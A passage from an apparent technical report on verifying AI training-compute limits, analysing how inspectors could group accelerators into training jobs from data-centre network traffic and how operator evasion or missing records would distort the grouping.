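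Grouping is easiest when each job takes whole servers, because all eight cards in a server then belong to the same job. On Alibaba's platform, 83.1 per cent of containers have eight network cards, the usual number for a full training server. If every job uses whole servers, the records from one rail are enough to list the servers in each multi-server job. The inspector could then cut monitoring costs by tapping only one-eighth of the cards and multiplying the number of endpoints in each group by eight to count the job's cards. But an operator who knew which rail was tapped could run a job on the other seven.

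**Contiguous blocks.** Operators often put a job on neighbouring servers that share leaf switches. The likely job boundaries then follow the cabling, which helps an inspector who has records from the leaf switches. A common leaf switch has 64 ports and uses half for servers, so a set of eight leaf switches, one per rail, serves a block of 32 servers with 256 accelerators. A job that fits in the block and stays on its rails sends nothing to the spine, so an inspector who taps only the spine can't see it.

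The 512-accelerator job needs two such blocks. Suppose that each block holds four of the eight copies of the model. Each data-parallel ring then crosses between the blocks twice, and there are 64 rings, so 128 edges cross the spine. If the operator instead puts the first four pipeline stages in one block and the last four in the other, each of the 64 pipelines crosses once. In both cases, the crossing edges have no endpoints in common:

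| Placement of the 64 servers | Edges that cross the spine, out of 960 | Graph from a complete spine tap |
|---|---|---|
| One block with room for all 64 servers | 0 | Empty |
| Two blocks of 32, with four copies of the model in each | 128 | 128 separate pairs |
| Two blocks of 32, with four pipeline stages in each | 64 | 64 separate pairs |
| Random servers from 16 blocks of 32 | About 900 | Almost certainly eight groups of 64 |

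Joining the pairs by server would not solve the problem. In the second row, it would give 16 groups of 16 accelerators, and half of the job would still be missing.

Some large clusters don't have this blind spot. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta network in which each leaf switch serves the accelerators in one rack, regardless of their position in it. Any message to another rack must go up to the next level of switches, where a tap could record it. Higher switches connect groups of racks, called zones, and also connect several buildings. Because wiring differs between clusters, an inspector needs the wiring plan before deciding where to put taps.

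**Scattered servers.** The last row of the table assumes the operator picks 64 servers at random from 512. The chance that two of them are in the same block is 31/511, or about 6 per cent, so 94 per cent of the edges cross the spine. Scattering therefore makes a spine tap much more useful. But a server's physical location no longer hints at which job it belongs to, because servers in the same rack may now work on different jobs. Scattering also mixes the traffic of many jobs on the same links, which makes link totals harder to interpret.

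Scattering a job across the network used to slow it down, and on some networks it still does. In Meta's network, the delay between accelerators in different racks of the same zone is seven times the delay within a rack, and between buildings it is 30 times. Newer designs reduce this slowdown. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, describe an Ethernet system built to perform consistently wherever the operator places a job. They trained a model on 16 servers chosen at random from a cluster of 36. A training step took 667 milliseconds when the job ran alone and 668 when 16 other servers flooded the network with traffic. On conventional Ethernet, the same flood raised the time from 735 to 1,180 milliseconds. The experiment did not compare scattered placement with contiguous placement, but it suggests that operators now have less reason to keep a job in one block.

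Suppose that two jobs share 64 servers, with one using accelerator positions 1 to 4 in each server and the other using positions 5 to 8. Each job has 256 accelerators, with four-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and eight copies of the model. Their combined communication graph has eight disconnected groups of 64 accelerators, exactly like the graph of the single 512-accelerator job.

The volumes can match too. If each of the two models has the same width as the 110-billion-parameter model but half as many layers, it has about 55 billion parameters. Splitting it among 32 accelerators gives each one the same number of parameters as before, so the ring and pipeline transfers are also the same size. Joining groups by server would produce a false merge, reporting the two jobs as one, while leaving the groups separate would produce eight jobs. The inspector would need other evidence,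 such as whether all eight groups send traffic in the same rhythm.

Shared servers are a minority on Alibaba's platform, where 8.9 per cent of containers have four network cards and about 8 per cent have some other number below eight. Sharing could become more common under a treaty, because an operator could declare one large run as two smaller jobs on the same servers. Requiring large jobs to use whole servers would remove much of the ambiguity about job boundaries.

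PXN has also removed some cross-rail traffic that might have helped here. NVIDIA gives the example of a server in which positions 1 to 4 hold one copy of a model and positions 5 to 8 hold another. Positions 1 and 5 hold the same part of the model, so they join the same all-reduce. Before PXN, a ring that entered the server at position 1 had to leave from position 5, so it crossed between rails. The resulting edges would have shown that both halves of the server worked on one job. With PXN, accelerator 5 can pass the data back to accelerator 1 over the local links, and the data leaves through the network card at position 1.

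### When a rack is one scale-up domain

The larger the scale-up domain, the less of a job is visible in data-centre network traffic. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a design for clusters of GB300 racks, each of which joins 72 accelerators in one domain. Each rack has 18 trays of four accelerators. The network has four rails, one for each position in a tray, so 18 accelerators in the same rack share each rail. NVIDIA's eight-rack GB200 system also uses rail-optimized wiring.

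A job that fits in one rack need not use the scale-out network, and a larger job's traffic splits into smaller groups than it would with eight-accelerator servers. Consider a 576-accelerator job whose accelerators exchange network data only with their counterparts in other domains. The job appears as eight groups of 72 accelerators if it runs on 72 servers of eight, but as 72 groups of eight if it runs on eight racks of 72. An inspector who failed to join the 72 groups would count 72 jobs instead of one.

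The share of bytes that reach the network also falls. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step all-gather, a collective that gives every member a complete copy of data initially split among them. Accelerators first exchange pieces with their counterparts in other domains, then share the results locally. With x accelerators in each of y domains and D bytes of data, the first step moves (y − 1)D bytes over the network and the second moves y(x − 1)D bytes over local links. The network's share is therefore (y − 1)/(xy − 1). For 576 accelerators, this is 12.3 per cent with domains of eight and 1.2 per cent with domains of 72.

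Even 1.2 per cent is easy to detect. If the job shares 220 gigabytes of parameters this way, each accelerator still receives about 2.7 gigabytes over the network. The inspector's difficulty is working out which accelerators belong to the same job, and the large domain helps somewhat. If each rack works on only one job, a single edge between two racks links 144 accelerators. But the network records don't show whether the operator has divided a rack among several jobs.

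The location of the taps matters here too. In NVIDIA's design, each leaf switch serves two racks. If a ring passes through eight racks in order, every second link stays under a leaf switch, so a spine tap records four of the ring's eight links. The graph from that tap would contain four separate pairs of racks.

Google's domains are larger still. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes superpods of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, Google's current training chip. The company's Virgo network can connect more than 134,000 of these chips, or about 14 superpods. Taps on Virgo could reveal that several superpods are working together, but could miss a run confined to one.

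### Several parallel networks

Some of the largest training clusters now connect every accelerator to several separate networks, called planes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft in which an 800-gigabit network card divides its capacity into four or eight ports. Each port connects to a different plane, with its own leaf and spine switches. OpenAI uses this design in all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including the one in Abilene, Texas. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X also supports several planes. Khashab and colleagues report more than 1 million GPUs on Spectrum-X networks, including those on older single-plane versions.

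Planes can make monitoring cheaper. OpenAI's MRC protocol sprays each connection's packets evenly over all the planes, so taps on one of eight planes would record one-eighth of the traffic between each pair of endpoints. The inspector could build the graph from one plane if the taps covered all of that plane's leaf switches.

The operator could try to avoid the monitored plane. MRC lets operators list paths that the cards must not use, and a job that stopped using one of eight planes would lose only about 12 per cent of its network bandwidth. But the imbalance would be noticeable. Araujo and colleagues say that all planes normally have the same traffic statistics, and their engineers treat a difference as a sign of a fault. An inspector with trustworthy counters from every plane could make the same comparison. Alternatively, the inspector could switch the taps to a different plane without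 warning.

MRC also puts the receiving card's own address in an inner header, as Alibaba's platform does, so the collector should read the address there. The outer address of each packet contains its route, and a single connection typically uses 128 to 256 routes. A collector that read only the outer addresses could therefore mistake one destination for more than a hundred.

Spine taps can miss larger jobs in these clusters because each leaf switch serves more cards. With eight planes, a leaf switch connects to 256 cards instead of the 32 in a comparable single-plane network. The four cards in each server connect to different leaf switches, so one set of leaf switches can serve 256 servers with 1,024 accelerators. If a job runs within that set and its traffic stays on its rails, a spine tap records none of it. The accelerators in these clusters are faster than H100s, so a single set of leaf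 switches could serve a run above the draft treaty's ban threshold.

The largest runs are easier to detect from the spine. Araujo and colleagues describe a training job on 75,000 GPUs, too many for any single set of leaf switches to serve. They measured about 770 gigabits a second between two cards whether or not the traffic crossed the spine. The extra switches added only 1.5 microseconds of delay to short messages, so operators lose little by spreading smaller jobs out as well.

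### Networks without links between rails

Wang and colleagues proposed a rail-only network, which has no switches connecting one rail to another. They estimated that it would cut the cost of a network for 32,768 accelerators by 38 to 77 per cent, depending on switch size. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a working cluster with this kind of design. It has four leaf switches, each with its own four spine switches. Traffic between rails slows the job slightly, so avoiding it helps. Storage traffic uses a separate network.

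In a rail-only network, no cable or switch can carry traffic between rails, so no flow record can contain an edge between them, and a job that uses several rails always appears in several pieces. The inspector can be sure of this from the wiring and can monitor each rail separately. The engineers who built SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster, considered a rail-only network but chose a rail-optimized one, partly for its redundant paths. Its 16 leaf switches all connect to the same eight spine switches, so edges between rails remain possible.

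### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch connects one fibre to another by steering light, often with tiny mirrors. It doesn't read packets, so it produces no flow records, but its settings can reveal which accelerators the operator has joined. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) explains how Google uses these switches in its TPU clusters. The clusters are built from cubes of 64 chips, arranged four by four by four, with fixed electrical wiring inside. Optical links run from each face of a cube to the circuit switches, which Google sets to join cubes into a network of up to 8,192 chips for a particular job.

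Suppose a job uses 512 chips in eight cubes. The switch settings would show those eight cubes linked only to each other. An inspector who could read the settings would learn the group's size without recording any traffic. This could fill part of the gap that large scale-up domains create.

The settings show the operator's allocation, which may differ from the coupled group. Eight connected cubes could run one training job or several small ones, so 512 chips is an upper limit on the size of any job that stays within the group. Jobs smaller than a cube don't appear separately. A run that spans several pods would appear as several groups, because the pods communicate over a different network. The operator's software controls the switches, so an inspector would need an independent way to check the settings.

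Future systems may change the settings much more often. *Minimizing Optical Circuit Reconfigurations for Concurrent Collectives* (2026) examines designs that switch circuits during a single collective. In a test case with 64 scale-up domains, an ordinary schedule changed the circuits 62 times in one all-to-all, and an improved schedule changed them three times. The settings at any one moment would show only some of the job's connections, so the inspector would have to combine settings over at least one full training step, much as a flow matrix combines transfers over a time window.

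Cheaper optical switching could also enlarge the part of the cluster that network taps can't reach. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) cites a research design called InfiniteHBD, which uses optical switching to build a scale-up domain the size of a data centre. Its designers say it costs 31 per cent as much as NVIDIA's 72-accelerator system. In a data centre built this way, the switch settings might be the only network evidence of where one job ends and the next begins.

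## Grouping endpoints by who talks to whom

The simplest way to find jobs in a communication graph is to put two endpoints in the same group whenever a chain of edges links them, regardless of the direction of the traffic. Such a group is called a connected component.

Two accelerators can belong to the same component without exchanging data. In the 512-accelerator job, with ring all-reduces and a plain pipeline, each accelerator exchanges network data with at most four others, but following the edges from any one of them leads to all 64 accelerators on its rail.

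### The union-find procedure

In 1964, Bernard Galler and Michael Fischer published a fast method for finding components, now called union-find. It reads the flow records one at a time and gives each endpoint a pointer to a member of its group.

1. Put each endpoint in a group of its own, with a pointer to itself.
2. Take the next flow record. Follow the pointers from the source until they reach an endpoint that points to itself, which is the root of the group. Do the same from the destination.
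3. If both chains end at the same root, the two endpoints are already in one group, so change nothing. If the roots differ, point the root of the smaller group to the root of the larger one.
4. Repeat until no records remain. Endpoints with the same root form one component.

In the four-server example, A, B, C and D each start in their own group. A and B are joined, with A as the root, when the record of a transfer from A to B is processed. For the record from B to C, B's root is A and C is its own root, so C joins the group. The record from C to A changes nothing because both servers already have A as their root. D has no records, so it stays in its own group.

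Every merge reduces the number of groups by one, and the order of the records does not affect the final groups. In the 512-accelerator job, 504 merges reduce 512 groups to eight, one for each rail. The other 456 of the 960 edges connect endpoints that are already in the same group. These extra edges protect against gaps in the records, because the collector would have to miss at least three edges to cut any accelerator off from its rail.

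The procedure is fast enough to update the groups as records arrive, but it can't undo a merge. The collector therefore needs to keep the records, because if an inspector later finds that one was wrong, the collector has to start again without it.

### When components match jobs

Components match jobs only if different jobs never exchange traffic and each job's visible traffic connects all its members. Cloud platforms partly enforce the separation between jobs. The packet wrapping that Liu and colleagues describe keeps Alibaba's customers apart, but one customer may run several jobs. *SAKURAONE* describes a cluster with a single tenant, where a barrier between customers would not separate jobs. A government under inspection might likewise control every job in the building.

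Ordinary data centres are harder to divide this way because unrelated applications often share databases and login servers, whereas most AI training traffic stays within the job. *NetSlicer*, an earlier study, grouped machines into applications using network data alone, but it used a clustering algorithm designed for the task.

The requirement that traffic connect the whole job fails on rail-optimized networks, where the 512-accelerator job forms eight separate components.

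### How LLMPrism recognises jobs

LLMPrism, the fault-diagnosis system that Jiang and colleagues built at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, deals with this by adding a second step. After applying union-find to every flow in a one-minute window, it lists the servers that each group occupies and merges groups whose lists are identical.

For the 512-accelerator job, the flow step produces eight groups of 64. Each group has one accelerator in each of the same 64 servers, so the server step merges all eight into one job of 512. LLMPrism then identifies the type of traffic each pair exchanges, but this isn't necessary for finding the jobs.

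Requiring an exact match is cautious. Suppose one job uses positions 1 to 4 in servers 1 to 64, and another uses positions 5 to 8 in servers 33 to 96. They share 32 servers, but their lists differ, so the algorithm correctly keeps them apart. A rule that merged any groups with a server in common would combine them.

Jiang and colleagues tested job recognition on a cluster of 2,880 accelerators. LLMPrism found 19 jobs, and the researchers checked the result by hand with the company's own teams who were using the cluster. If each job used all eight positions in its servers and stayed on its rails, connected components without the server step would have given 152 groups, eight per job.

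The test shows that the method can work on a real production cluster, but it covered only 19 jobs. The researchers published no error rate for whole jobs and no count of false merges or false splits. Even if the method grouped all 19 jobs correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and treating the jobs as independent. All the jobs ran on one cluster, and the users had no reason to mislead anyone. An inspector could not rely on the customer to confirm a grouping, as an engineer looking for a fault can, because the inspector would be using the grouping to check what the customer said.

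Researchers have tested other monitoring methods against deliberate disguise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises training from hardware signals. Its dataset included 93 training workloads, 59 of which the researchers had disguised as inference or as work unrelated to machine learning. A similar test of job grouping would include junk traffic between jobs and hidden exchanges within them.

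### What a few wrong records do

Suppose two 512-accelerator jobs run on separate sets of 64 servers. The table shows what LLMPrism's algorithm would report with complete records and after various small changes.

| Change | Groups after the flow step | Jobs reported, by number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 512 and 512 |
| One stray flow between the jobs | One of 128, 14 of 64 | 448, 448 and 128 |
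| One stray flow between the jobs on each of the eight rails | Eight of 128 | 1,024 |
| The second job takes over one of the first job's servers during the window | Eight of 127 | 1,016 |
| Every accelerator reads from one storage server | One of 1,024, plus the storage server | 1,024 |
| The collector misses one of the first job's network cards | One of 63, 15 of 64 | 512, 448 and 63 |
| The collector misses eight of the first job's cards, each on a different rail and server | Eight of 63, eight of 64 | 512 and eight jobs of 63 |

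On a rail-optimized network, a stray flow between two jobs merges only one group from each, whereas it would merge the jobs completely if each formed a single component. The combined group covers 128 servers, so it no longer matches the other seven groups of either job. This produces one false merge and two false splits. An inspector might notice the error, because 448 is seven-eighths of 512 and the odd group covers exactly the servers of the other two jobs.

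A server that switches jobs during the measurement window distorts the grouping more than a stray flow does, because all eight of its cards appear in both jobs. Future clusters could move work between servers more often. In *MonkeyTree*, Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) propose relieving network congestion by moving parts of running jobs to other servers, with about nine seconds of overhead for each part moved. They built a five-server prototype and simulated larger clusters. In a simulation of 1,024 accelerators at 80 per cent load, the system started a round of moves every 102 minutes on average. A one-minute traffic matrix would rarely include a round, but a matrix for a whole day would include about 14. The system copies a job's state directly from the old server to the new one, so if two jobs swapped servers, the copying would create edges between the jobs.

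### Removing stray edges

A single stray flow between two groups is a bridge, an edge whose removal would split a component in two. The inspector could delete all bridges before looking for jobs. The 512-accelerator job has none, so it would lose no edges. But if a job runs on only two servers, its accelerators form one pair on each rail, so every edge is a bridge and deleting them would erase the job. This method would also fail if an operator sent junk traffic between two different pairs of endpoints, because neither edge would then be a bridge.

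A minimum number of bytes per edge would remove small stray flows, but it can also cut real connections. Zabreyko and colleagues list the traffic from one training step of Llama 3 70B on 128 accelerators, with eight-way tensor parallelism, four copies of the model and four pipeline stages. Data parallelism produces 840 gigabytes of network traffic and the pipeline produces 48. With ring all-reduces and a plain pipeline, that comes to about 6.6 gigabytes for each of 128 data-parallel edges and 0.5 gigabytes for each of 96 pipeline edges.

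At two steps a minute, the pipeline edges carry 1 gigabyte a minute and the data-parallel edges carry 13. A threshold of 5 gigabytes a minute, which did no harm to the 512-accelerator job, would remove every pipeline edge here. The algorithm would then report each pipeline stage, on its own four servers, as a separate job, giving four jobs of 32 accelerators instead of one of 128. A lower threshold would avoid this but give less protection against junk traffic.

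Another option is to keep only edges that recur, for example in at least eight of ten successive one-minute windows. This requires ten minutes of records instead of one and misses jobs shorter than eight minutes. It also keeps unrelated traffic that recurs, such as regular reads from storage.

An operator could evade a rule about recurring edges by reordering the ring. Zabreyko and colleagues point out that a ring's members can be in any order. If the software shuffled a ring of eight every minute, any given pair would be neighbours about 29 per cent of the time and would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being neighbours in at least eight of ten windows. Almost all the ring's edges would fail the test, even though the same eight accelerators exchanged gradients throughout.

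The inspector can counter this by looking for recurring groups instead of recurring edges. The collector runs union-find separately on each window and counts how often each pair of endpoints ends up in the same group. The shuffled ring is still grouped correctly because its membership never changes, and a single stray flow affects only one window in ten. Steady, low-volume junk traffic between two jobs would still merge them in every window.

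### Removing shared servers

LLMPrism's server step can't separate jobs that a shared storage server has merged. Clusters with a separate storage network, like those Kokolis and colleagues describe, avoid the problem.

Other clusters use one network for everything. *Sharing a Fabric with Collective Communication* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a drug-discovery model training on 16 accelerators of Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each server's four network cards carry both all-reduces and storage reads. In the worst case measured, reading from one of the storage systems made an all-reduce take 145 times as long.

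A byte threshold wouldn't reliably remove this storage traffic. Each accelerator on Tuolumne read about 18 megabytes per step, and steps averaged a third of a second with the faster of the two storage systems, so each accelerator read about 3.3 gigabytes a minute. If all of that came from one storage server, the edge to that server would be heavier than the pipeline edges in the Llama example. Spreading the reads over many servers would make each edge lighter but give the inspector more shared servers to find.

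The same researchers built a cache that copies training data to drives inside the servers. The first pass through the dataset took about 27 minutes. After that, the job's servers fetched training samples from one another instead of from the shared storage system. With a cache like this, an inspector would see many fewer edges to storage and more edges inside the job. But two jobs that shared a cache would still appear connected.

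An inspector without a reliable list of storage and control servers could delete every endpoint with more than, say, 100 partners before running union-find. The accelerators in the 512-accelerator job would remain, because even the densest all-to-all pattern gives each of them only 58 partners on the network. In a larger mixture-of-experts job, accelerators could exceed the limit and be deleted. On networks where switches add up the gradients, the rule could also delete the switch that connects the whole job.

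Deleting shared servers also lets an operator hide traffic by routing it through one. Suppose the 512-accelerator job splits into halves, each with four copies of the 110-billion-parameter model. Each half adds up its own gradients and sends the 220-gigabyte total to a supposed storage server, which forwards it to the other half. The server therefore receives and sends 440 gigabytes per step. On a single 400-gigabit link, this takes about 9 seconds in each direction, and the two directions can largely overlap. With eight links, it takes just over a second of a step that lasts about 30 seconds.

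If the inspector deletes that server, the run looks like two separate jobs of 256 accelerators, so they should keep the deleted server's records and check them separately. A storage server that receives hundreds of gigabytes every 30 seconds and immediately forwards them to a different group of accelerators is probably doing more than storing files.

### Missing network cards

Missing records can split a job even when its components are intact. If the collector misses one card, the other 63 accelerators on that rail still form one group, but the group's server list has 63 entries instead of 64 and no longer matches the other groups' lists. Eight missing cards out of 512 are enough to break the job into eight pieces.

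The problem gets worse as jobs grow. If the collector has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing each card, independently of the others, it has a 60 per cent chance of detecting every card in a 512-card job, but a chance of under 2 per cent for a 4,096-card job. An exact-match rule is therefore most likely to split the largest jobs, which would be the most important to identify under a treaty.

Liu and colleagues report that a connection failure of more than four seconds can stop the whole job, so a missing card is more likely to mean a gap in the monitoring than a broken card. For example, they found a fault on Alibaba's platform that sent traffic over ordinary internet protocols instead of direct memory access between servers. A collector that recorded only packets on the RoCEv2 port would miss that traffic.

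The inspector could accept lists that almost match. A common measure of similarity is the number of servers in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. In the case with eight missing cards, any two of the job's lists share 62 servers out of 64, or 97 per cent. Merging groups with at least 90 per cent similarity would restore the job, apart from the missing cards, but it may also merge separate jobs that share most of their servers. If one job used half of each of 64 servers and another used the other half of 60 of them, their similarity would be 94 per cent, so this rule would merge two jobs that the exact-match rule would keep apart.

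### Two jobs on the same servers

Even with perfect records, LLMPrism's server step falsely merges two 256-accelerator jobs that each use half of the same 64 servers.

Two large jobs are unlikely to occupy exactly the same servers by chance. Two small jobs could do so more easily, because a scheduler that fills half-empty servers may put two jobs that each use four accelerators per server on the same pair of servers.

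A cloud provider could reduce these errors by matching lists of containers instead of servers. On Alibaba's platform, different customers' containers can run on the same server, and the provider knows which cards belong to each container. Matching containers would separate the two 256-accelerator jobs if each had its own containers. But if an operator split a single 512-accelerator job across two containers per server, with four accelerators in each, the same method would count it as two 256-accelerator jobs.

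## Grouping endpoints by strength of connection

Union-find treats a stray one-gigabyte transfer the same as a gradient ring that moves 12 gigabytes a minute. Accidental traffic between jobs is usually much lighter than training traffic, so an inspector can try to separate jobs by the number of bytes on each edge.

Community detection is the task of finding groups of nodes that are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of a network. Researchers developed many of its methods for social and biological networks, where members of a group tend to have many links to one another. In training traffic, by contrast, each member of a ring of 1,024 accelerators exchanges data with only two others in the ring.

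### Two jobs and a stray transfer

Suppose two jobs, each with 256 accelerators, train separate copies of the 110-billion-parameter model. Each job fills 32 servers, with eight-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and four copies of the model. The inspector adds up the traffic of the eight cards in each server and treats the server as one node, which brings the eight rails together. Each job then has 32 ring edges and 28 pipeline edges, and every edge carries about 84 gigabytes a minute, counting both directions. If a server in one job sends 1 gigabyte to a server in the other during one minute, union-find would report a single job of 512 accelerators.

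Any threshold between 1 and 80 gigabytes a minute would separate the jobs correctly. But thresholding treats each edge separately, so it could break up the 128-accelerator Llama 3 job, whose pipeline stages are connected by several light edges in parallel.

A cut avoids this by adding up all the traffic across a boundary. It divides the nodes into a set S and the rest, and its weight is

cut(S) = Σ w_ij, for every i in S and every j outside S,

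where w_ij is the number of bytes that i and j exchange. The minimum cut is the division with the lowest weight. In this example it separates the two jobs and weighs 1 gigabyte.

Every connected graph has a minimum cut, so the inspector also needs a rule for when to stop cutting. Within either job, the lightest cut detaches one server at the end of a pipeline and severs three edges that carry about 250 gigabytes a minute. That is 80 per cent of a typical server's total traffic, which is about 315 gigabytes a minute. The cut between the jobs carries 0.3 per cent of that total, so a rule that accepted only cuts below 10 per cent would separate the two jobs and then stop.

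The same rule would keep the Llama 3 job together, but only by a small margin. On each rail, the four pipeline edges between one stage and the next carry a total of about 2 gigabytes per step, which is 14 per cent of what a typical accelerator in the job exchanges.

Another approach is to use conductance, which divides the bytes crossing a boundary by the total traffic of all the endpoints on the side with less traffic. Traffic between two endpoints on the same side counts twice, once for each end. The boundary between the two jobs has a conductance of 1/10,091, or about 0.0001. A cut through the middle of one job's pipelines has a conductance of 0.07, and a cut that separates a single server has a conductance of 1.

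Conductance works less well for long rings. Cutting a ring of n equal edges in half severs two edges, and the traffic of the endpoints in each half adds up to that of n edges, so the conductance is 2/n. For 1,024 accelerators this is 0.002. An inspector who split every group with a conductance below 0.01 would keep halving the ring into 16 pieces of 64 accelerators. The minimum-cut rule would leave the ring whole, because the two severed edges carry as much traffic as one accelerator exchanges in total.

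These rules offer little protection against an operator who wants to mislead the inspector. The operator could defeat the 10 per cent rule by sending 32 gigabytes of junk a minute between the two jobs, about 1 per cent of what a single 400-gigabit link can carry. Conversely, two halves of one training run that exchanged only 1 gigabyte a minute would look exactly like two jobs with a stray transfer between them.

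### Modularity and the ring

The best-known measure in community detection is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It scores a proposed grouping by comparing the traffic inside each group with the amount expected by chance:

Q = Σ [w/W − (d/2W)²], summed over all groups.

Here W is the total weight of all edges, w is the weight of the edges inside a group, and d is the total traffic of the group's members, as in conductance. The first term is the share of all traffic that stays inside the group. The second is the share that would stay inside if every endpoint kept its total traffic but exchanged it with random partners. Software searches for the grouping with the highest Q.

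Consider a single job whose n accelerators form a ring, with a weight of 1 on every edge, so that W = n. Cut the ring into k equal arcs, where k is at least two. Each arc has n/k accelerators, n/k − 1 internal edges and a total traffic of 2n/k. It therefore contributes (n/k − 1)/n − 1/k² to the score, and the k arcs together give

Q = 1 − k/n − 1/k.

Cutting the ring into more arcs increases the share of severed edges, k/n, but reduces the penalty for large groups, 1/k. The derivative of the score with respect to k is −1/n + 1/k², which is zero when k = √n. For 1,024 accelerators, the highest-scoring grouping is 32 arcs of 32, with a score of 1 − 1/32 − 1/32, or 0.94. The correct grouping is a single group, which severs no edges and scores 1 − 1 = 0.

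Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *On Modularity Clustering* that the highest-modularity division of any large ring has about √n pieces of nearly equal size. The high score makes this false split harder to notice, because Fortunato and Barthélemy write in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real groups. One warning sign is that the boundaries are arbitrary, because shifting them all by one accelerator gives the same score. As a result, 32 different sets of boundaries share the highest score.

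For an inspector, this would be a serious false split. A run on 1,024 H100s that was just large enough for the draft treaty to ban would appear as 32 jobs of about 3 × 10²² operations, each of which would need only approval and monitoring.

Brandes and colleagues also proved that if every node has an equal link to every other, modularity is highest when all the nodes are in a single group. Grouping by modularity would therefore keep a job together if its software had every accelerator exchange equal amounts of data directly with every other (an all-to-all), but would split the same accelerators if the software passed data around a ring.

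The two 256-accelerator jobs have pipelines as well as rings, and modularity still prefers to cut them up:

| Grouping of the 64 servers | Share of traffic severed | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0% | 0 |
| The two real jobs | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| Each job in two pieces of four pipeline stages | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Each job in three pieces of three, two and three stages | 13.6% | 0.69 |
| Each job in four pieces of two stages | 20.4% | 0.67 |

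Real groups can fall short of the highest possible modularity in other fields too. Brandes and colleagues re-examined a well-known study of friendships in a karate club that later split in two. The actual split had a modularity of 0.383, while the highest possible was 0.431. They also proved that finding the grouping with the highest modularity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large graph. Most software therefore approximates it.

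### The resolution limit

Modularity can also merge small jobs. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that it may fail to separate groups below a certain size, called the resolution limit, which depends on the whole network. Suppose two equal groups have one link to each other and one link each to the rest of the network. If the network has L links, modularity merges the groups when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. In their example, 30 groups of five nodes form a ring. Every pair of nodes within a group is linked, and a single link connects each group to the next. The correct grouping scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888.

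If an inspector counted every edge equally, a 256-accelerator job with 60 edges would reach this limit in a graph of 7,200 edges. That is 120 such jobs, or about 31,000 accelerators, which is well within the size of a modern cluster. Separate jobs can merge in error only if stray traffic creates an edge between them.

Weighting edges by bytes helps. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) likewise found that suitable weights can greatly improve modularity's resolution. Merging two groups with total traffic d₁ and d₂ raises the score if the traffic between them exceeds d₁d₂/2W, where W is the total traffic in the cluster. If two 256-accelerator jobs exchanged a stray gigabyte, they would merge only if the cluster held about 10,000 jobs of that size.

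Small jobs can still be merged by mistake. Suppose two jobs use two servers each, and the servers in each job exchange 84 gigabytes a minute. If a stray gigabyte passes between the jobs, they merge once the total traffic in the graph exceeds about 14,000 gigabytes a minute. Three 256-accelerator jobs elsewhere in the building would generate enough traffic to cause this, even if they never exchanged data with the small jobs.

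Some versions of modularity multiply the second term of the formula by an adjustable number, γ. A high value favours small groups and a low value favours large ones. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that when group sizes vary widely, no value of γ prevents both the merging of small groups and the splitting of large ones, even if other methods find the groups easily.

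Data centres have this mix of sizes. Suppose the graph contains the two small jobs and a ring of 1,024 servers with 84 gigabytes a minute on each edge. With W in gigabytes a minute, γ must be below 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ × W to keep the ring whole and above 7 × 10⁻⁵ × W to keep the small jobs apart. The required minimum is about 1,500 times the allowed maximum, so no value of γ does both.

A related measure, the constant Potts model, applies a fixed penalty for every pair of nodes in a group instead of comparing the group's traffic with random traffic. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports that, under a standard definition, this model has no resolution limit. Large jobs elsewhere in the building would therefore not affect how small ones are grouped. But the model would still penalise large rings, because nearly all pairs in a ring exchange no data and each of those pairs adds to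 the penalty.

### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model describes how a graph might have arisen by chance. Each endpoint i belongs to a block z_i, and the probability of an edge between two endpoints depends only on their blocks. If A_ij is 1 when endpoints i and j share an edge and 0 when they don't, and P_ij is the probability for their two blocks, then the likelihood of the whole graph is

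Π P_ij^A_ij × (1 − P_ij)^(1 − A_ij), multiplied over all pairs.

Software fits a block model by searching for the blocks and connection probabilities that make the observed graph most likely. Weighted versions also model the number of bytes on each edge. Members of a block can exchange most of their data with other blocks, whereas modularity favours groups whose members mainly exchange data with each other. For example, the accelerators in one pipeline stage could form a block and send most of their traffic to the next block.

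The plain model describes a ring poorly because it places edges at random within a block. Every accelerator in a ring has exactly two partners, but if 1,024 accelerators had an average of two partners each, chosen at random, about 14 per cent would have none.

Adding blocks never makes the best fit worse, so the software needs a rule for when to stop adding them. A common choice is minimum description length, which minimises the combined length of the descriptions of the blocks and the edges. Cutting a ring of n accelerators into k arcs improves the natural logarithm of the likelihood by about n ln k − k ln(2n/k), which shortens the description of the edges by the same amount. Recording which arc each accelerator belongs to adds n ln k, which is always more. For 1,024 accelerators and 32 arcs, the cut saves 3,416 and adds 3,549, so the software correctly keeps the ring whole.

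The same rule can merge separate jobs. Suppose one stray edge connects two jobs, each a ring of 256 accelerators. If the model ignores bytes, treating the jobs as two blocks improves the log-likelihood by about 350. Recording the blocks adds a larger penalty of 512 × ln 2, or about 355, so the model would treat them as one job.

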